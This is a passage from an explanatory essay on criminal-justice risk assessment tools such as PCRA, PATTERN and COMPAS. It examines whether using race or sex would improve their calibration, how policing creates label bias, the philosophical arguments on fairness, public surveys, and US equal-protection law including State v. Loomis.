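| PCRA category | Any arrest, Black | Any arrest, white | Violent arrest, Black | Violent arrest, white |
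|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Low to moderate | 30% | 27% | 8% | 7% |
| Moderate | 49% | 48% | 16% | 14% |
| High | 62% | 66% | 23% | 19% |

In the moderate category, the gap between Black and white people is one percentage point, while the gap between men and women was 15 points in the later study by the same researchers and John Monahan. Adding sex to the PCRA would therefore change many people's estimated risk, but adding race would change very little. The small changes that adding race would make to estimates of violence risk would mostly raise Black people's estimates.

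Without the matching, white people had 19% lower odds of arrest than Black people with the same score, and 26% lower odds of a violent arrest. But the unmatched white group was older and included more women, and the PCRA overstates the risk of women and people over 40. So some of this apparent racial gap may come from how the tool handles sex and age.

In the matched sample, Black people also had higher scores on average, at 7.4 out of 18 compared with 6.2 for White people. Criminal history accounted for two-thirds of the difference, and employment and education for most of the rest. As Chouldechova points out, a tool free from predictive bias can still have a disparate impact, depending on how officials use it. If prisons released only people with low PCRA scores, a larger share of Black people than of White people would stay in prison, even though the scores were about equally accurate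 for both groups.

### PATTERN's errors by race

PATTERN doesn't use race either, but people with the same score reoffend at different rates depending on their racial or ethnic group. The National Institute of Justice compared each group released from federal prison in fiscal 2019 with white people who had the same score. The table shows how much more or less often each group reoffended within three years, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a gap that could easily be due to chance.

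| Group | Any reoffending, men | Any reoffending, women | Violent arrest, men | Violent arrest, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −6.6 | −7.9 | +4.9 | +1.6 |
| Hispanic | −4.3 | −4.4 | +1.3 | +0.9* |
| Asian | −9.3 | −9.9* | −2.1* | −3.3* |
| Native American | +12.5 | +11.1 | +1.4* | +2.2* |

The general scales overpredict reoffending by Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people, and underpredict it for Native Americans. The gap for Black women was smaller, at 6.9 points, among those released a year earlier.

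The review's counts also give the share of men in each general category who reoffended:

| Category | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 32.3% | 29.7% | 30.8% | 19.6% | 56.0% |
| Medium | 63.1% | 55.3% | 58.0% | 53.3% | 77.9% |
| High | 80.4% | 75.6% | 75.7% | 80.3% | 87.4% |

Native American men in the low category were about as likely to reoffend as Black men in the medium category. But men in the low category can earn extra time credits, while those in the medium category have to petition the warden to use the credits they have.

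The error in a group's scores also depends on its size, as it does for women. Black men are 42% of the men in the data, so they pull the overall rate towards their own. The 58.9% rate for all men in the medium category overstates Black men's risk by less than four points. Native Americans are only 4% of the men, and the overall rate for the low category understates their risk by almost 25 points.

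Black women fare worse than Black men. Their average general score was almost the same as white women's (20.5 and 20.3), but 26.6% reoffended, compared with 34.2% of white women. In the medium category, the rate for all women overstates Black women's risk by about nine percentage points, close to COMPAS's error for high-scoring women in Broward.

Error rates also differ by race. Among men who did not reoffend, PATTERN's general scale put 41% of Black men and 19% of white men in the medium or high category. COMPAS had a similar gap in false positive rates but was roughly calibrated by race. Whether a tool appears biased often depends on the measure used. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (Joshi, 2025) found significant bias against Black people under several definitions of fairness, but no bias, or bias against white people, under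 others.

### What a race-aware PATTERN would do

Adding race to the Bureau of Prisons' general scales would lower the scores of Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people's and raise those of Native Americans. Adding it to the violence scales would raise Black men's scores. Among men rated high risk for violence, police arrested 43% of Black men for a violent crime, compared with 32% of white men.

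These changes would partly cancel out for Black men, because a prisoner must be rated minimum or low on both scales to earn the extra credits. Of all the men rated medium or high on the general scale, 86% had the same rating for violence. Lowering the general score alone would not restore those men's credits, and some Black men could lose credits because of a higher violence score.

Black women would gain more than Black men, because their general scores overstate their risk by more. Nearly two-thirds of the women rated medium or high on the general scale were rated minimum or low for violence. For these women, a lower general score could be enough to earn the extra credits.

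### How policing can mislead a race-aware model

All these figures measure crime by arrests or returns to prison. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, the data have label bias, and a race-aware model can reproduce that bias.

Suppose a county releases 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, all with the same criminal record. In each group, 400 people commit one new crime. Police patrol group B's neighborhoods more heavily, so they arrest 300 of its 400 offenders but only 200 of group A's.

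The recorded rates are then 20% for group A and 30% for group B. A race-blind model predicts a 25% risk for everyone, while a race-aware model predicts each group's recorded rate. If the court detains people whose predicted risk is at least 28%, it will release everyone under the race-blind model. Under the race-aware model, it will detain all of group B and none of group A, although both groups are equally likely to commit a crime.

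An auditor using the same arrest records would not notice the problem, because the aware model would pass a calibration test and the blind one would appear to understate group B's risk.

Policing also affects the records that go into a model. Suppose police have always made arrests for half of group A's crimes and three-quarters of group B's. People with two prior arrests have committed four crimes on average in group A, compared with about 2.7 in group B. If each past crime adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a new one, their true risks are 40% in group A and about 27% in group B.

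After release, police arrest half of group A's offenders and three-quarters of group B's, so the recorded rate is 20% in both groups. The inflated records and the heavier policing after release cancel out. The blind and aware models give everyone the same score, and an auditor finds no bias, although people in group B are a third less likely to commit a crime.

If police then started treating the groups equally and arrested half of the offenders in each, group B's recorded rate would fall to about 13%. An aware model would now lower group B's scores. So correcting for race can raise a group's scores, lower them or leave them unchanged, depending on how policing has changed since people acquired their records.

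Skeem and Lowenkamp reject the idea that the PCRA is just "bias predicting bias". They found that problems such as unemployment and drug use help predict violent arrests even after accounting for criminal history, and they cite research in which similar tools predicted crimes that people admitted to. This is good evidence that the scores track real behavior, but it doesn't prove that a given score corresponds to the same amount of crime in both groups. In the example, records predict crime within each group and still overstate group B's risk relative to group A's.

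### Which corrections are easier to trust

On PATTERN's general scales, Black people are rearrested less often than white people with the same score. Heavier policing after release can't explain this gap, because it would make their rearrest rate higher. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, the true gap is larger than the recorded one, and Black people's scores should fall by even more than the arrest data suggest.

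But it could explain some of the violence gap among Black men, where the correction would raise scores. It would explain the whole gap in the high category only if police arrested Black men about 34% more often than white men for the same violence. Skeem and Lowenkamp cite victim surveys in which about 60% of robbery victims described a Black attacker, in line with arrest records. That makes such a large difference less likely for robbery, though these surveys can't compare people with the same PATTERN score.

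Native Americans are a harder case because their gap is large for general reoffending but small, and possibly due to chance, for violent arrests. General reoffending includes returns to federal custody, which can result from breaking a supervision rule. The gap in general reoffending may therefore partly reflect how closely officers supervise people and how they respond to minor offenses.

None of this is certain, because police may solve a smaller share of the crimes committed by Black people than of those committed by others. Arrests would then understate Black people's risk, and lowering their scores could be a mistake.

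Relying on biased arrest data in a sex-aware score would mainly harm the victims of women whom the court wrongly released. If police are harsher towards a racial minority, a race-aware score can instead lead courts to jail members of the group that the ban on using race is supposed to protect.

### Would a better outcome solve the problem?

Developers could reduce label bias by predicting only arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion. Skeem and Lowenkamp prefer this measure, but such arrests are rare. In their sample, 7% of people were arrested for a violent crime, compared with 27% for any crime, so estimates for small groups are less precise. A tool that predicts only violence also won't identify people who are likely to commit burglary or fraud.

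Changing the outcome a model predicts doesn't remove bias from its inputs. A model that predicts violent arrests may still count old drug arrests in a person's record. A less biased outcome also doesn't necessarily lower a minority's scores, since PATTERN's gap for Black men reverses when the outcome is violence.

Reconviction has a different advantage, because it requires a guilty verdict or a guilty plea. Suppose police arrest 200 of the 400 offenders in each group, plus 100 innocent people in group B. The arrest rates are again 20% and 30%. If the courts convict everyone arrested who is guilty and no one who is innocent, the conviction rate is 20% in both groups, which removes the error caused by the false arrests.

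In the original example, however, the extra 100 people arrested in group B were guilty. If courts convict 60% of the people arrested in each group, the conviction rates are 12% and 18%, so group B still looks one and a half times as risky. Using convictions instead of arrests can filter out baseless arrests, but it still misses crimes for which police never arrested anyone. It can also introduce new errors if prosecutors treat the groups differently or innocent people plead guilty to get out of jail.

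The Justice Department has been considering this change for several years. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023), researchers and advocates urged the department in September 2022 to consider an outcome based on convictions. A year later, the Bureau of Prisons announced a partnership with a data science program at the University of California, Berkeley, to build a reconviction measure. In its January 2026 audit, GAO reported that researchers were still assessing whether they could obtain the data and that it was too soon to tell whether they could collect and use it. The department's duty to report to Congress each year on the First Step Act expired in 2025.

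### Correcting PATTERN without scoring people by race

Officials have tried to reduce the racial disparities without adding race to PATTERN. In April 2022, the Attorney General raised the cut-off between the low and medium categories on the general scales. This made more people eligible for extra credits, including a greater proportion of minority prisoners. The change did not affect how scores related to reoffending in each group, so the errors remained.

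The consultants who review PATTERN have since tested a more direct method. Hester, Ridgeway and Labrecque (2025), in *Fairness Regularized Risk Assessment Models*, use race to choose the weights but not to score anyone. Their model minimizes

prediction error + λ × miscalibration by race

The second term measures how much rearrest rates differ between racial groups with the same score. If λ is zero, the model is trained only for accuracy. As λ rises, the model becomes somewhat less accurate, but rearrest rates at each score become more similar across groups.

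In their results, the overall AUC fell slightly, from 78% to 77%. It fell by one point for white and Black people and two for Hispanic people, and calibration within racial groups improved.

But this is a form of training with a hidden attribute, so the model can only improve calibration by changing the weights on other inputs. Without constraints, it may lower a person's predicted risk for having a more serious criminal record. Hester and colleagues therefore require predicted risk to rise with a more serious record and fall with participation in prison programs. Their method also assumes the rearrest data are accurate. If policing inflates a group's rearrest rate, training will push the model's predictions toward the inflated rate.

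### The case for leaving race out

People have a stronger historical reason to distrust official uses of race than of sex in criminal justice. Skeem and Lowenkamp cite 2014 figures showing that young Black men were six times as likely as young white men to be in prison. A tool that raised a man's score for being Black could add to a disparity that the state helped create.

Stigma is also a greater concern when the correction raises a group's scores. A race-aware violence scale used by prison staff would rate a Black man as more dangerous than a white man with the same record, much as the psychologist did before the jury in Duane Buck's trial. Lowering Black people's general scores would not rate them as more dangerous, but the Bureau would have to explain why it used race on one scale and not the other.

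Feedback can make the initial error worse. In the first example, the aware model gives group B a 30% risk. If officers then supervise the group more closely and catch 340 of its 400 offenders instead of 300, the next version of the model will give the group a 34% risk, although the group's behavior hasn't changed. This process raises scores for a heavily policed minority but can lower them for women, because officers watch low-risk people less closely.

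American courts also scrutinize official uses of race more strictly than uses of sex, so a race-aware score would be harder to defend even if it were more accurate.

### The case for using it

Leaving race out does not prevent racial disadvantage. PATTERN has never used race, yet its general recidivism scales overstate Black women's risk by about as much as COMPAS overstates the risk of high-scoring women overall. Anyone who thinks Broward should correct women's COMPAS scores needs a reason not to correct Black women's PATTERN scores. Label bias is a weak reason here, because if Black women are policed more heavily, their scores should be lower still.

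Critics of race-aware scores sometimes appeal to equal treatment. Issues in Science and Technology's *What is “Fair”?* quotes Stanford researchers who considered giving white defendants higher scores than equally risky Black defendants, to narrow the gap in error rates. They called this "a violation of the fundamental tenet of equal treatment". But correcting for miscalibration gives the same score to people with the same risk. If equal treatment means treating equally risky people alike, the principle is an argument against PATTERN's current general scores.

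Race can also help a model weight its other inputs. The PCRA counts being unmarried as a sign of weak social ties. Skeem and Lowenkamp suggest that being unmarried may be a poorer sign of this for Black people, because it is more common among them. They found that the tool's items on social ties and drug use predicted arrests less well for Black people than for white people. A race-aware tool could give these items less weight for Black people without adding or subtracting points for race itself.

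Correcting for race is easiest to justify when it lowers the scores of a group that police may already arrest too readily, as it does for Black women on PATTERN's general scale. It is hardest to justify when it would raise that group's scores, because the apparent difference in risk may come from policing.

### Does the inequality come from the algorithm?

In *Bias In, Bias Out*, the law professor Sandra Mayson argues that racial inequality in risk assessment comes more from the past that predictions rely on than from the algorithm. If past arrests reflect unequal policing, or unequal conditions that lead to crime, any prediction based on them will carry that inequality forward. Removing race from the tool doesn't solve this problem, and neither does getting rid of the tool, because a judge who relies on experience and a defendant's record faces the same problem.

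This explains the difference in average PCRA scores well, since most of that difference comes from criminal history. It explains PATTERN's errors less convincingly. The consultants improved calibration using the same kind of data, so how developers build a tool also matters.

Mayson focuses on what officials do with a high score. If they used scores to offer help instead of to jail people, groups with higher scores would get more of that help. But the two uses are hard to separate. A high PCRA score brings closer supervision as well as services, and a judge can send someone to prison for refusing required treatment.

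## Is it unfair to judge a man by his sex?

With a sex-aware score, a court can jail a man and release a woman who has the same record. He did not choose his sex, and good behavior can't change it. This is a strong objection to using forecasts to decide how long to punish people. It is a weaker reason to prefer a sex-blind score, because that score also predicts what a person will do from what others have done.

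### The man's complaint

In the invented county, a court that uses the sex-aware score and a 55% threshold detains all 240 men with high records and releases all 40 women with high records. Of the detained men, 72 would not have reoffended, while 16 of the released women will. The court can therefore detain a man who would not have reoffended and release a woman who will, even though the only difference it saw between them was their sex.

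The blind score would have put the same 72 men in jail, so switching to the aware score doesn't make them worse off. They object to being treated differently from the women. The court could remove that difference by returning to the blind score, but this would put the women back in jail without helping any of the men. The complaint is stronger at a threshold of 48%, where the aware score sends another 320 men to jail, half of whom would not have reoffended.

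### Starr's case against using sex

In *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, Starr (2014) argues against using sex, age, schooling, employment and similar inputs at sentencing. By then, courts in at least twenty states were using risk scores to decide some sentences. Much of the article concerns the Constitution, but its main arguments are also moral.

Starr argues that people have a right to be treated as individuals, and that a group's average is a poor guide to any one member. She uses height as an example. From a simulated sample of 400 people, she could estimate with 95% confidence that women's average height was between 64.5 and 65.3 inches, but predicting one woman's height with the same confidence required a range of 59.5 to 70.3 inches. Reoffending is harder to predict than height. Sex alone predicts who is taller than average with an AUC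 of 82.5%, while the best recidivism tools Starr found reached about 75% and many were closer to 65%. PATTERN has since reached 78%.

This argument would rule out far more than using sex, because neither a tool that used only criminal records nor a judge relying on experience can identify which individuals will reoffend. A bail court only needs to know whether a person's chance of reoffending is above its threshold.

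Starr accepts that government can't avoid generalizing and objects only to certain kinds of generalization. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, whom she cites, defends many generalizations, such as a single blood-alcohol limit for all drivers, but thinks some are especially harmful, including those about sex. Starr still has to explain what makes sex special, since she concedes that men as a whole are not a disadvantaged group. She replies that the men who receive longer sentences will mostly be young, poor and not white. In 2009, Black men were about fifty times as likely as white women to be incarcerated, and a tool that adds points for being young and male could widen that gap.

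That is a serious harm wherever using a sex-aware score puts more men in jail. In the invented county, this happens at a 48% threshold but not at 55%, so a court would need to check the effect at its own threshold.

Starr also argues that inputs like sex add little predictive power, so the state loses little by dropping them. Sex does add little by the usual measures, but these can miss large errors in women's scores. In the invented county, adding sex barely improves the AUC, but it corrects women's scores, which are far too high without it.

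### Blame and forecasts

Another objection is that punishment should depend on what people have done, regardless of what they may do next. John Monahan, one of the researchers who found that the PCRA overstates women's risk, has argued that sentencing tools should include only risk factors that also bear on blame, which in practice means past and present crimes. This rule would exclude both sex and age. Youth and mental illness can raise a risk score, even though many people think they make an offender less blameworthy.

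A score may also lead judges to give less weight to blame. In a small experiment, Starr asked people to sentence two fictional defendants who had committed slightly different versions of the same crime. Half of the participants also saw the defendants' risk scores. Those who didn't see the scores gave the longer sentence to the defendant who seemed more blameworthy, while those who did gave it to the higher-risk defendant. Starr calls the results tentative because judges in real cases might act differently.

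These are good reasons to keep risk scores out of sentencing, but they apply to sex-blind scores too. If a judge adds a year to a man's sentence because a sex-blind tool puts his risk at 66%, the judge is punishing him for a forecast just as much as if a sex-aware tool had put it at 70%.

The argument from blame also has little force at bail, where no court has yet convicted the defendant. Monahan himself defends using sex in civil commitment, where the state confines people because they are dangerous, without claiming to punish them. Pretrial detention to prevent crime is closer to civil commitment than to a prison sentence.

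### Judging people by what others did

Judge Michael Marcus, whom Starr quotes, argues that courts don't treat like offenders alike if they ignore "factors that make them quite unalike in risk". Starr answers that nobody is entitled to benefit from a favorable generalization about their sex, just as nobody should suffer from an unfavorable one. On this view, a woman isn't entitled to better treatment because other women behave well.

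That doesn't settle the matter, because the court has no neutral estimate to fall back on. The blind score gives a woman with a high record a 65.7% risk because six of every seven people with that record are men. Whichever score the court uses, it will judge her by other people's behavior. It can only choose which people, and if it ignores her sex, most of them are men.

Age raises a similar difficulty for critics of sex-aware scores, because nobody chooses their age, yet most risk tools count youth against a defendant. Starr points out that age differs from sex in that everyone who is young grows older. Over a lifetime, a rule that is harsh on the young and lenient with the old treats everybody alike, whereas most men are never scored as women. This difference is real but smaller than it looks, since a man jailed at 22 because of his age benefits from the later leniency only if police arrest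 him again when he is older.

### Does ignoring sex wrong women?

According to Research Outreach, Melissa Hamilton thinks the justice system "disserves women" when its tools ignore sex, but she considers it an open question whether law and ethics allow a tool to include sex explicitly.

Castro describes a bail system that labels women high risk on weaker evidence than men, so that the two sexes have the same false positive rate. He calls this deeply unfair because it makes some women bear a burden to compensate for men's bad behavior. Nobody designed COMPAS to do this, but it came close in Broward, where men and women had almost identical false positive rates even though women were lower risk than men with the same score.

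In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen gives a reason to doubt that such a mismatch is unfair. He imagines 500 men and 500 women applying for a job. Because past sexism kept women from gaining experience, 180 of the men but only 20 of the women are qualified. The hiring committee correctly judges 90% of the qualified applicants and 90% of the unqualified applicants of each sex. It therefore approves 194 men, 162 of them qualified, and 66 women, 18 of them qualified.

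A man approved by the committee has an 84% chance of being qualified, and an approved woman has a 27% chance, so the committee's judgments are badly miscalibrated. Yet it would have judged each applicant the same way if their sex had been different, and Lippert-Rasmussen thinks most people would see no unfair bias. He finds no good reason to treat sentencing differently from hiring, so he concludes that fairness doesn't require calibration in sentencing either.

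Lippert-Rasmussen supports this with a test adapted from Long, on which an inequality gives the members of a group a complaint only if it gives them a reason to wish they belonged to the other group. He is writing about race, but the test can also be applied to sex. In the invented county, a woman with a high record would have received the same blind score if she had been a man, so she has no complaint about it. Under the sex-aware score, a man with a high record has a reason to wish the court had scored him as a woman, so the test does not rule out his complaint.

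But the test does not detect one kind of unfairness. Suppose a court refused to hear alibis. It would treat defendants with and without alibis the same, and nobody with an alibi would have reason to wish they had none. Yet those with alibis could still complain that the court had ignored evidence in their favor. Women can likewise complain that a blind score ignores evidence in theirs.

A critic could answer that an alibi concerns what the defendant did, while her sex is informative only because of how other women behave. But developers of risk tools use a criminal record in much the same way. Although the convictions are hers, they decide how many points to give them by looking at how often other people with similar convictions reoffended.

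The hiring example also differs from bail in two ways. An employer who doubts an applicant's qualifications can set a test or call a reference, but a court cannot check whether a defendant will reoffend. And if the employer corrected the miscalibration by favoring men, women would lose jobs because of earlier discrimination against them, whereas the correction in Broward would release women.

### Why men and women differ

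Hellman (2020) argues in *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms* that courts should focus on why sex predicts the trait they are interested in. If past injustice is the likely reason, and using sex would make the effects of that injustice worse, they should presume that using it is wrong. In the early 1970s, for example, the American armed forces used sex to decide which service members had a dependent spouse. Sex predicted this well, but largely because injustice had kept women out of work. Different fitness standards for men and women are easier to defend, since injustice probably doesn't explain why men can do more chin-ups.

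Hellman is unsure whether injustice causes men's higher rate of violence. The evidence about testosterone conflicts. Upbringing may explain some of the difference, but she doubts that every difference in how people raise boys and girls is unjust. Even if injustice is the cause, she thinks courts may presumptively use sex as an input, because most sex-based injustice has harmed women and using sex lowers women's scores. She is more suspicious of ranking women only against other women, as COMPAS did by default, because this raises their scores.

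Christopher Slobogin, who reviewed the article for the legal website Jotwell, compares this approach to anti-subordination. He also notes that Hellman doesn't treat the duty as absolute, so a strong enough public interest could outweigh it.

Hellman's answer about risk scores doesn't quite follow from her principle. She considers which sex has suffered more injustice overall, but the principle concerns the injustice that produced the difference in scores between men and women. If families and schools unjustly push boys towards violence, then the men with high scores are among the victims, and jailing them for longer makes their situation worse. The same is true if police arrest men for things they would overlook in women. Lenient policing of women probably can't explain the whole gap in violent arrests, but Hellman leaves open whether boys' upbringing is unjust in this way. Until that is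 settled, her principle could support the man's complaint as well as the woman's.

### Lowering women's scores without raising men's

One compromise would let courts use sex only to reduce a person's score or sanction. Frase and colleagues (2015), quoted in Palo Alto University's summary of the PCRA study, argue that it may be fair to give women lighter sanctions because their risk is lower, if men's sanctions "are proportionate to their current offenses and prior convictions".

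Suppose a man and a woman commit the same burglary, have the same record, and deserve at most two years in prison. The judge gives him two years and her 18 months because she is less likely to reoffend. He has received no more than he deserves, so his only complaint is that she was luckier. He would have a much stronger complaint if the judge had given him three years because men are more likely to reoffend.

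This treats what people deserve as a ceiling. Someone who thinks equally guilty people deserve equal sentences will still object to her 18 months. The condition also allows a judge to raise a man's sentence because of his sex, for example from 20 months to 24, as long as it stays under the ceiling. A legislature that wanted to prevent this would need a separate rule.

Under a lower-only rule at bail, the court in the invented county would keep the blind scores for men and lower women's scores to their actual risk. As before, preventing an offense counts as a gain of 100 units, and detaining someone counts as a loss of 55 or 48 units, depending on the threshold.

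| Threshold | Scores | Men jailed | Women jailed | Offenses prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Blind | 240 | 40 | 184 | 3,000 |
| 55% | Lower-only | 240 | 0 | 168 | 3,600 |
| 55% | Sex-aware | 240 | 0 | 168 | 3,600 |
| 48% | Blind | 240 | 40 | 184 | 4,960 |
| 48% | Lower-only | 240 | 0 | 168 | 5,280 |
| 48% | Sex-aware | 560 | 0 | 328 | 5,920 |

At a 55% threshold, the compromise gives the same result as the sex-aware score. Forty women go free, no additional man goes to jail, and there are 16 more offenses. At a 48% threshold, the compromise releases 320 men whom the sex-aware score would detain, which leads to 160 more offenses. By the court's own values this is a net loss, though a small one for each man, because their risk is only two percentage points above the threshold.

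The rule doesn't always protect men. If the county fills its 280 jail places with the highest-scoring defendants, lowering the women's scores moves men up the list. Forty men with medium records then take the women's places, although no man's score has risen. To keep its promise to men, the county has to leave those places empty and accept the 16 extra offenses.

Virginia has run a similar program. According to a description Starr cites, it diverted 25% of nonviolent offenders who were headed for prison to other sanctions. The risk tool took sex into account, and a 2002 evaluation reported that young men had great difficulty qualifying. If the state diverts a fixed share of offenders, each woman who qualifies because of her sex takes the place of someone else.

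The compromise is also hard to make consistent. The blind score is an average over men and women, so a court that knows the score overstates women's risk also knows that it understates men's. Jailing someone needlessly may be worse than releasing someone who reoffends, but the court should already have taken this into account when it set the threshold, so it doesn't justify the uneven correction.

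The idea that sex may justify leniency but never harshness has a different problem, because reducing women's sentences can produce the same set of sentences as increasing men's. Frase and colleagues avoid this problem at sentencing by comparing men's punishments with what their crimes deserve. At bail there is no deserved punishment to use for comparison, because the law presumes the defendant innocent.

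A sex-aware tool can also raise a woman's score, as PATTERN's general scale does for the 62-year-old with a recent infraction. If officials used the women's scale only when it lowered a woman's score, they would leave out upward corrections like this one, and women's scores would be too low on average.

Starr opposes lower-only rules for practical reasons as well. A judge who has seen a high score can't easily forget it. A judge who expects to reduce the sentence later may start with a longer one. Prosecutors can work out the scores themselves and push for more time. She also worries that if the justice system spares the groups with favorable traits, most voters will have even less reason to care about how many people it locks up.

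### What people think

Most people reject the use of sex when researchers simply ask about it. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, surveyed 234 Americans with a bachelor's degree. Only 17.5% thought a recidivism tool should use sex, compared with 35.5% for age, 6% for race and 91.5% for criminal history. Age had twice as much support as sex, although people don't choose their age or their sex.

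The main part of the study was an experiment. Each participant saw 14 pairs of real Maryland defendants with similar criminal histories and judged whether it was fair that a model had rated one defendant in each pair low risk and the other high risk. Some participants saw only the criminal histories, while others also saw the defendants' race, sex or age. The share of "fair" ratings was 54.0% with no added information, 54.2% with sex, 55.9% with race and 58.5% with age. None of the differences was statistically significant.

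Nguyen and colleagues conclude that age and sex should count when officials decide whether two defendants are alike, and that race should not. The ratings don't support this distinction, which rests on separate arguments, such as men's higher rate of violence. The averages could also hide opposite reactions, if people accepted the difference when the man had the higher rating and objected when the woman did. In the written comments that mentioned sex, the most common view was that the ratings were unfair and sex should make no difference.

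In an earlier survey of 100 online workers, 26% said it was fair to use sex in a bail tool, but 55% said it was fair if it made the predictions more accurate.

In *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021) surveyed a representative sample of 1,009 American adults, as well as 209 computer scientists and 249 lawyers. Participants chose between a bail tool that ignored a defendant's sex and one that used it, or made the same choice for race. Among members of the public given no further information, 65% preferred the sex-blind tool and 90% the race-blind one.

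Other participants first read a short passage in which experts argued that a blind tool overstates the risk of women or of Black defendants. Support for using the attribute rose, leaving people close to indifferent, on average, between the two tools. The effect was about as large among lawyers and computer scientists as among the public. For sex, the public's shift was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), with roughly 60 people in each group.

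A third version gave release rates for each tool. The blind tool released half of the women and half of the men. The sex-aware tool's rates ranged from 30% of women and 70% of men to 70% of women and 30% of men. Support for the sex-aware tool grew with the share of women it released, even though the share of men it released fell by the same amount. People were not told how either tool would affect crime.

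Nyarko and colleagues infer that many people see blindness as a way to protect disadvantaged groups and will give it up when it fails. They suggest that officials build both a blind tool and an aware one, compare them on past cases, and adopt the aware one only if it helps the protected group. Unlike a lower-only rule, this would still allow the aware tool to raise men's scores.

The passage about sex was one-sided, which limits what the experiment can show about fairness to men. People read that women commit fewer violent crimes and that a blind tool therefore overstates women's risk, which doesn't follow if the other inputs already account for the difference. They also read that the blind tool was discriminatory, and they saw no argument on the other side. In a better test, they would also read that the court may jail a man and release a woman with the same record.

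## Does the law allow a risk score to use sex?

US law hasn't settled whether a risk score can use sex. Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider a score that took sex into account, but the defendant hadn't raised the strongest constitutional objection. A score that used race would almost certainly be unconstitutional. If a score ignores sex and overstates a woman's risk, she has few ways to challenge it, and a 2025 executive order weakened one of them.

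### State v. Loomis

In 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five crimes over a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores, which were high on all three risk scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk tools, which suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

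Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, and his case reached the Wisconsin Supreme Court as *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). He argued, among other things, that the score violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure, because it took his sex into account. The court had already held in *State v. Harris* that due process forbids a judge to sentence someone on the basis of sex. But the defendant must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge did so.

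The two sides disagreed about what COMPAS did with sex, and neither could check, because Northpointe kept the formula secret. Rosenberg (2015), in *Brief of Defendant-Appellant*, argued for Loomis that COMPAS counted sex as a risk factor, so relying on the score amounted to punishing him for being male. Schimel and Remington (2016), in *Brief of Plaintiff-Respondent*, replied for the state that the assessment had no question about sex and that the software used sex only to choose a comparison group, ranking men against men and women against women. They added that Loomis's score would have been higher if COMPAS had compared him with both sexes.

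The court ruled against Loomis without deciding which account was right. It reasoned that a tool that ignores sex will misclassify both men and women. It concluded that COMPAS's use of sex "promotes accuracy", which it said benefits defendants as well as the justice system. It also found no proof that the trial judge had relied on Loomis's sex. The judge had given other reasons for the sentence, and later said he would have imposed the same one without the scores.

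The argument about accuracy supports a tool that uses sex as an input, but not the tool the state described, which ranks people within their own sex. Schimel and Remington compared risk to height. A six-foot man looks slightly tall among men who average 5'10", and much taller in a mixed group that averages 5'8". His height is the same in both groups, and a judge needs the equivalent of that height, which is how likely the man is to reoffend, rather than his rank. Ranking people within their own sex tends to lower men's scores and raise women's, although women reoffend less. If the state described COMPAS correctly, the court approved the use of sex because it thought this improved accuracy, when it probably made the scores less accurate.

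The court also barred judges from using COMPAS scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and from treating them as the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. Judges must give independent reasons for the sentence, and the reports must carry written warnings, including one that some studies question whether COMPAS rates minority offenders too high. None of the required warnings mentions sex. *State v. Loomis*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, argues that the warnings will do little good because they don't tell judges how far to discount a score.

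The court noted that Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, the most direct challenge to treating men and women differently. He had cited *Craig v. Boren*, the leading case on sex-based rules that rest on statistics, but without that claim the court didn't have to apply it. The court also didn't decide whether a tool may add points for being male, or whether officials may use sex in a score that settles the outcome by itself. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, which left the Wisconsin ruling in place without endorsing it.

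### Equal protection and sex

The Fourteenth Amendment requires states to give people the equal protection of the laws, and courts apply the same principle to the federal government. A court reviews a challenge to a sex-based rule in three steps.

The legal analysis begins by asking whether the government classifies people by sex. It does if it uses a tool that adds points for being male or has separate models or cut-offs for men and women. Lightbourne, in *Damned Lies & Criminal Sentencing Using Evidence-Based Tools*, argues that ranking men only against men is also a classification, even if points are assigned the same way for everyone. An audit that compares results for men and women is legally much safer, because it doesn't affect anyone's score.

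The government must then show that the classification serves an important objective, which is the easy step. Lightbourne accepts that protecting the public is probably important enough, and a county could add that it wants to avoid jailing women who pose little risk. The county would have a weaker case if it argued only that using sex made the court's work easier, because the Supreme Court has rejected administrative convenience as a justification.

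Finally, the classification must be substantially related to that objective, and the government must prove that it is. The Supreme Court requires an "exceedingly persuasive" justification. This standard is called intermediate scrutiny because it is stricter than the test for most laws but more lenient than the test for classifications by race.

*Craig v. Boren* (1976) is the main obstacle at this step. Oklahoma let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, arguing that young men were more likely to drive drunk. Its figures showed police had arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, compared with 0.18% of women the same age. The Supreme Court struck down the law. It considered 2% far too weak a connection to justify a rule for all young men, and said states can't rely on "statistically measured but loose-fitting generalities" about groups.

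If the only problem in Oklahoma was the loose fit, a risk score that uses sex should have a better chance of surviving a legal challenge. The beer law restricted every young man, although 98% of them had not been arrested for drunk driving. In the invented county, only 30% of the men with high records would not reoffend, so detaining all the men with high records is a much closer fit. But young men in Oklahoma were 11 times as likely as young women to be arrested for drunk driving, while men in the moderate band of the federal PCRA were only about 1.4 times as likely as women to be rearrested. A critic could argue that if sex was too weak a guide to drunk driving, it is an even weaker guide to reoffending.

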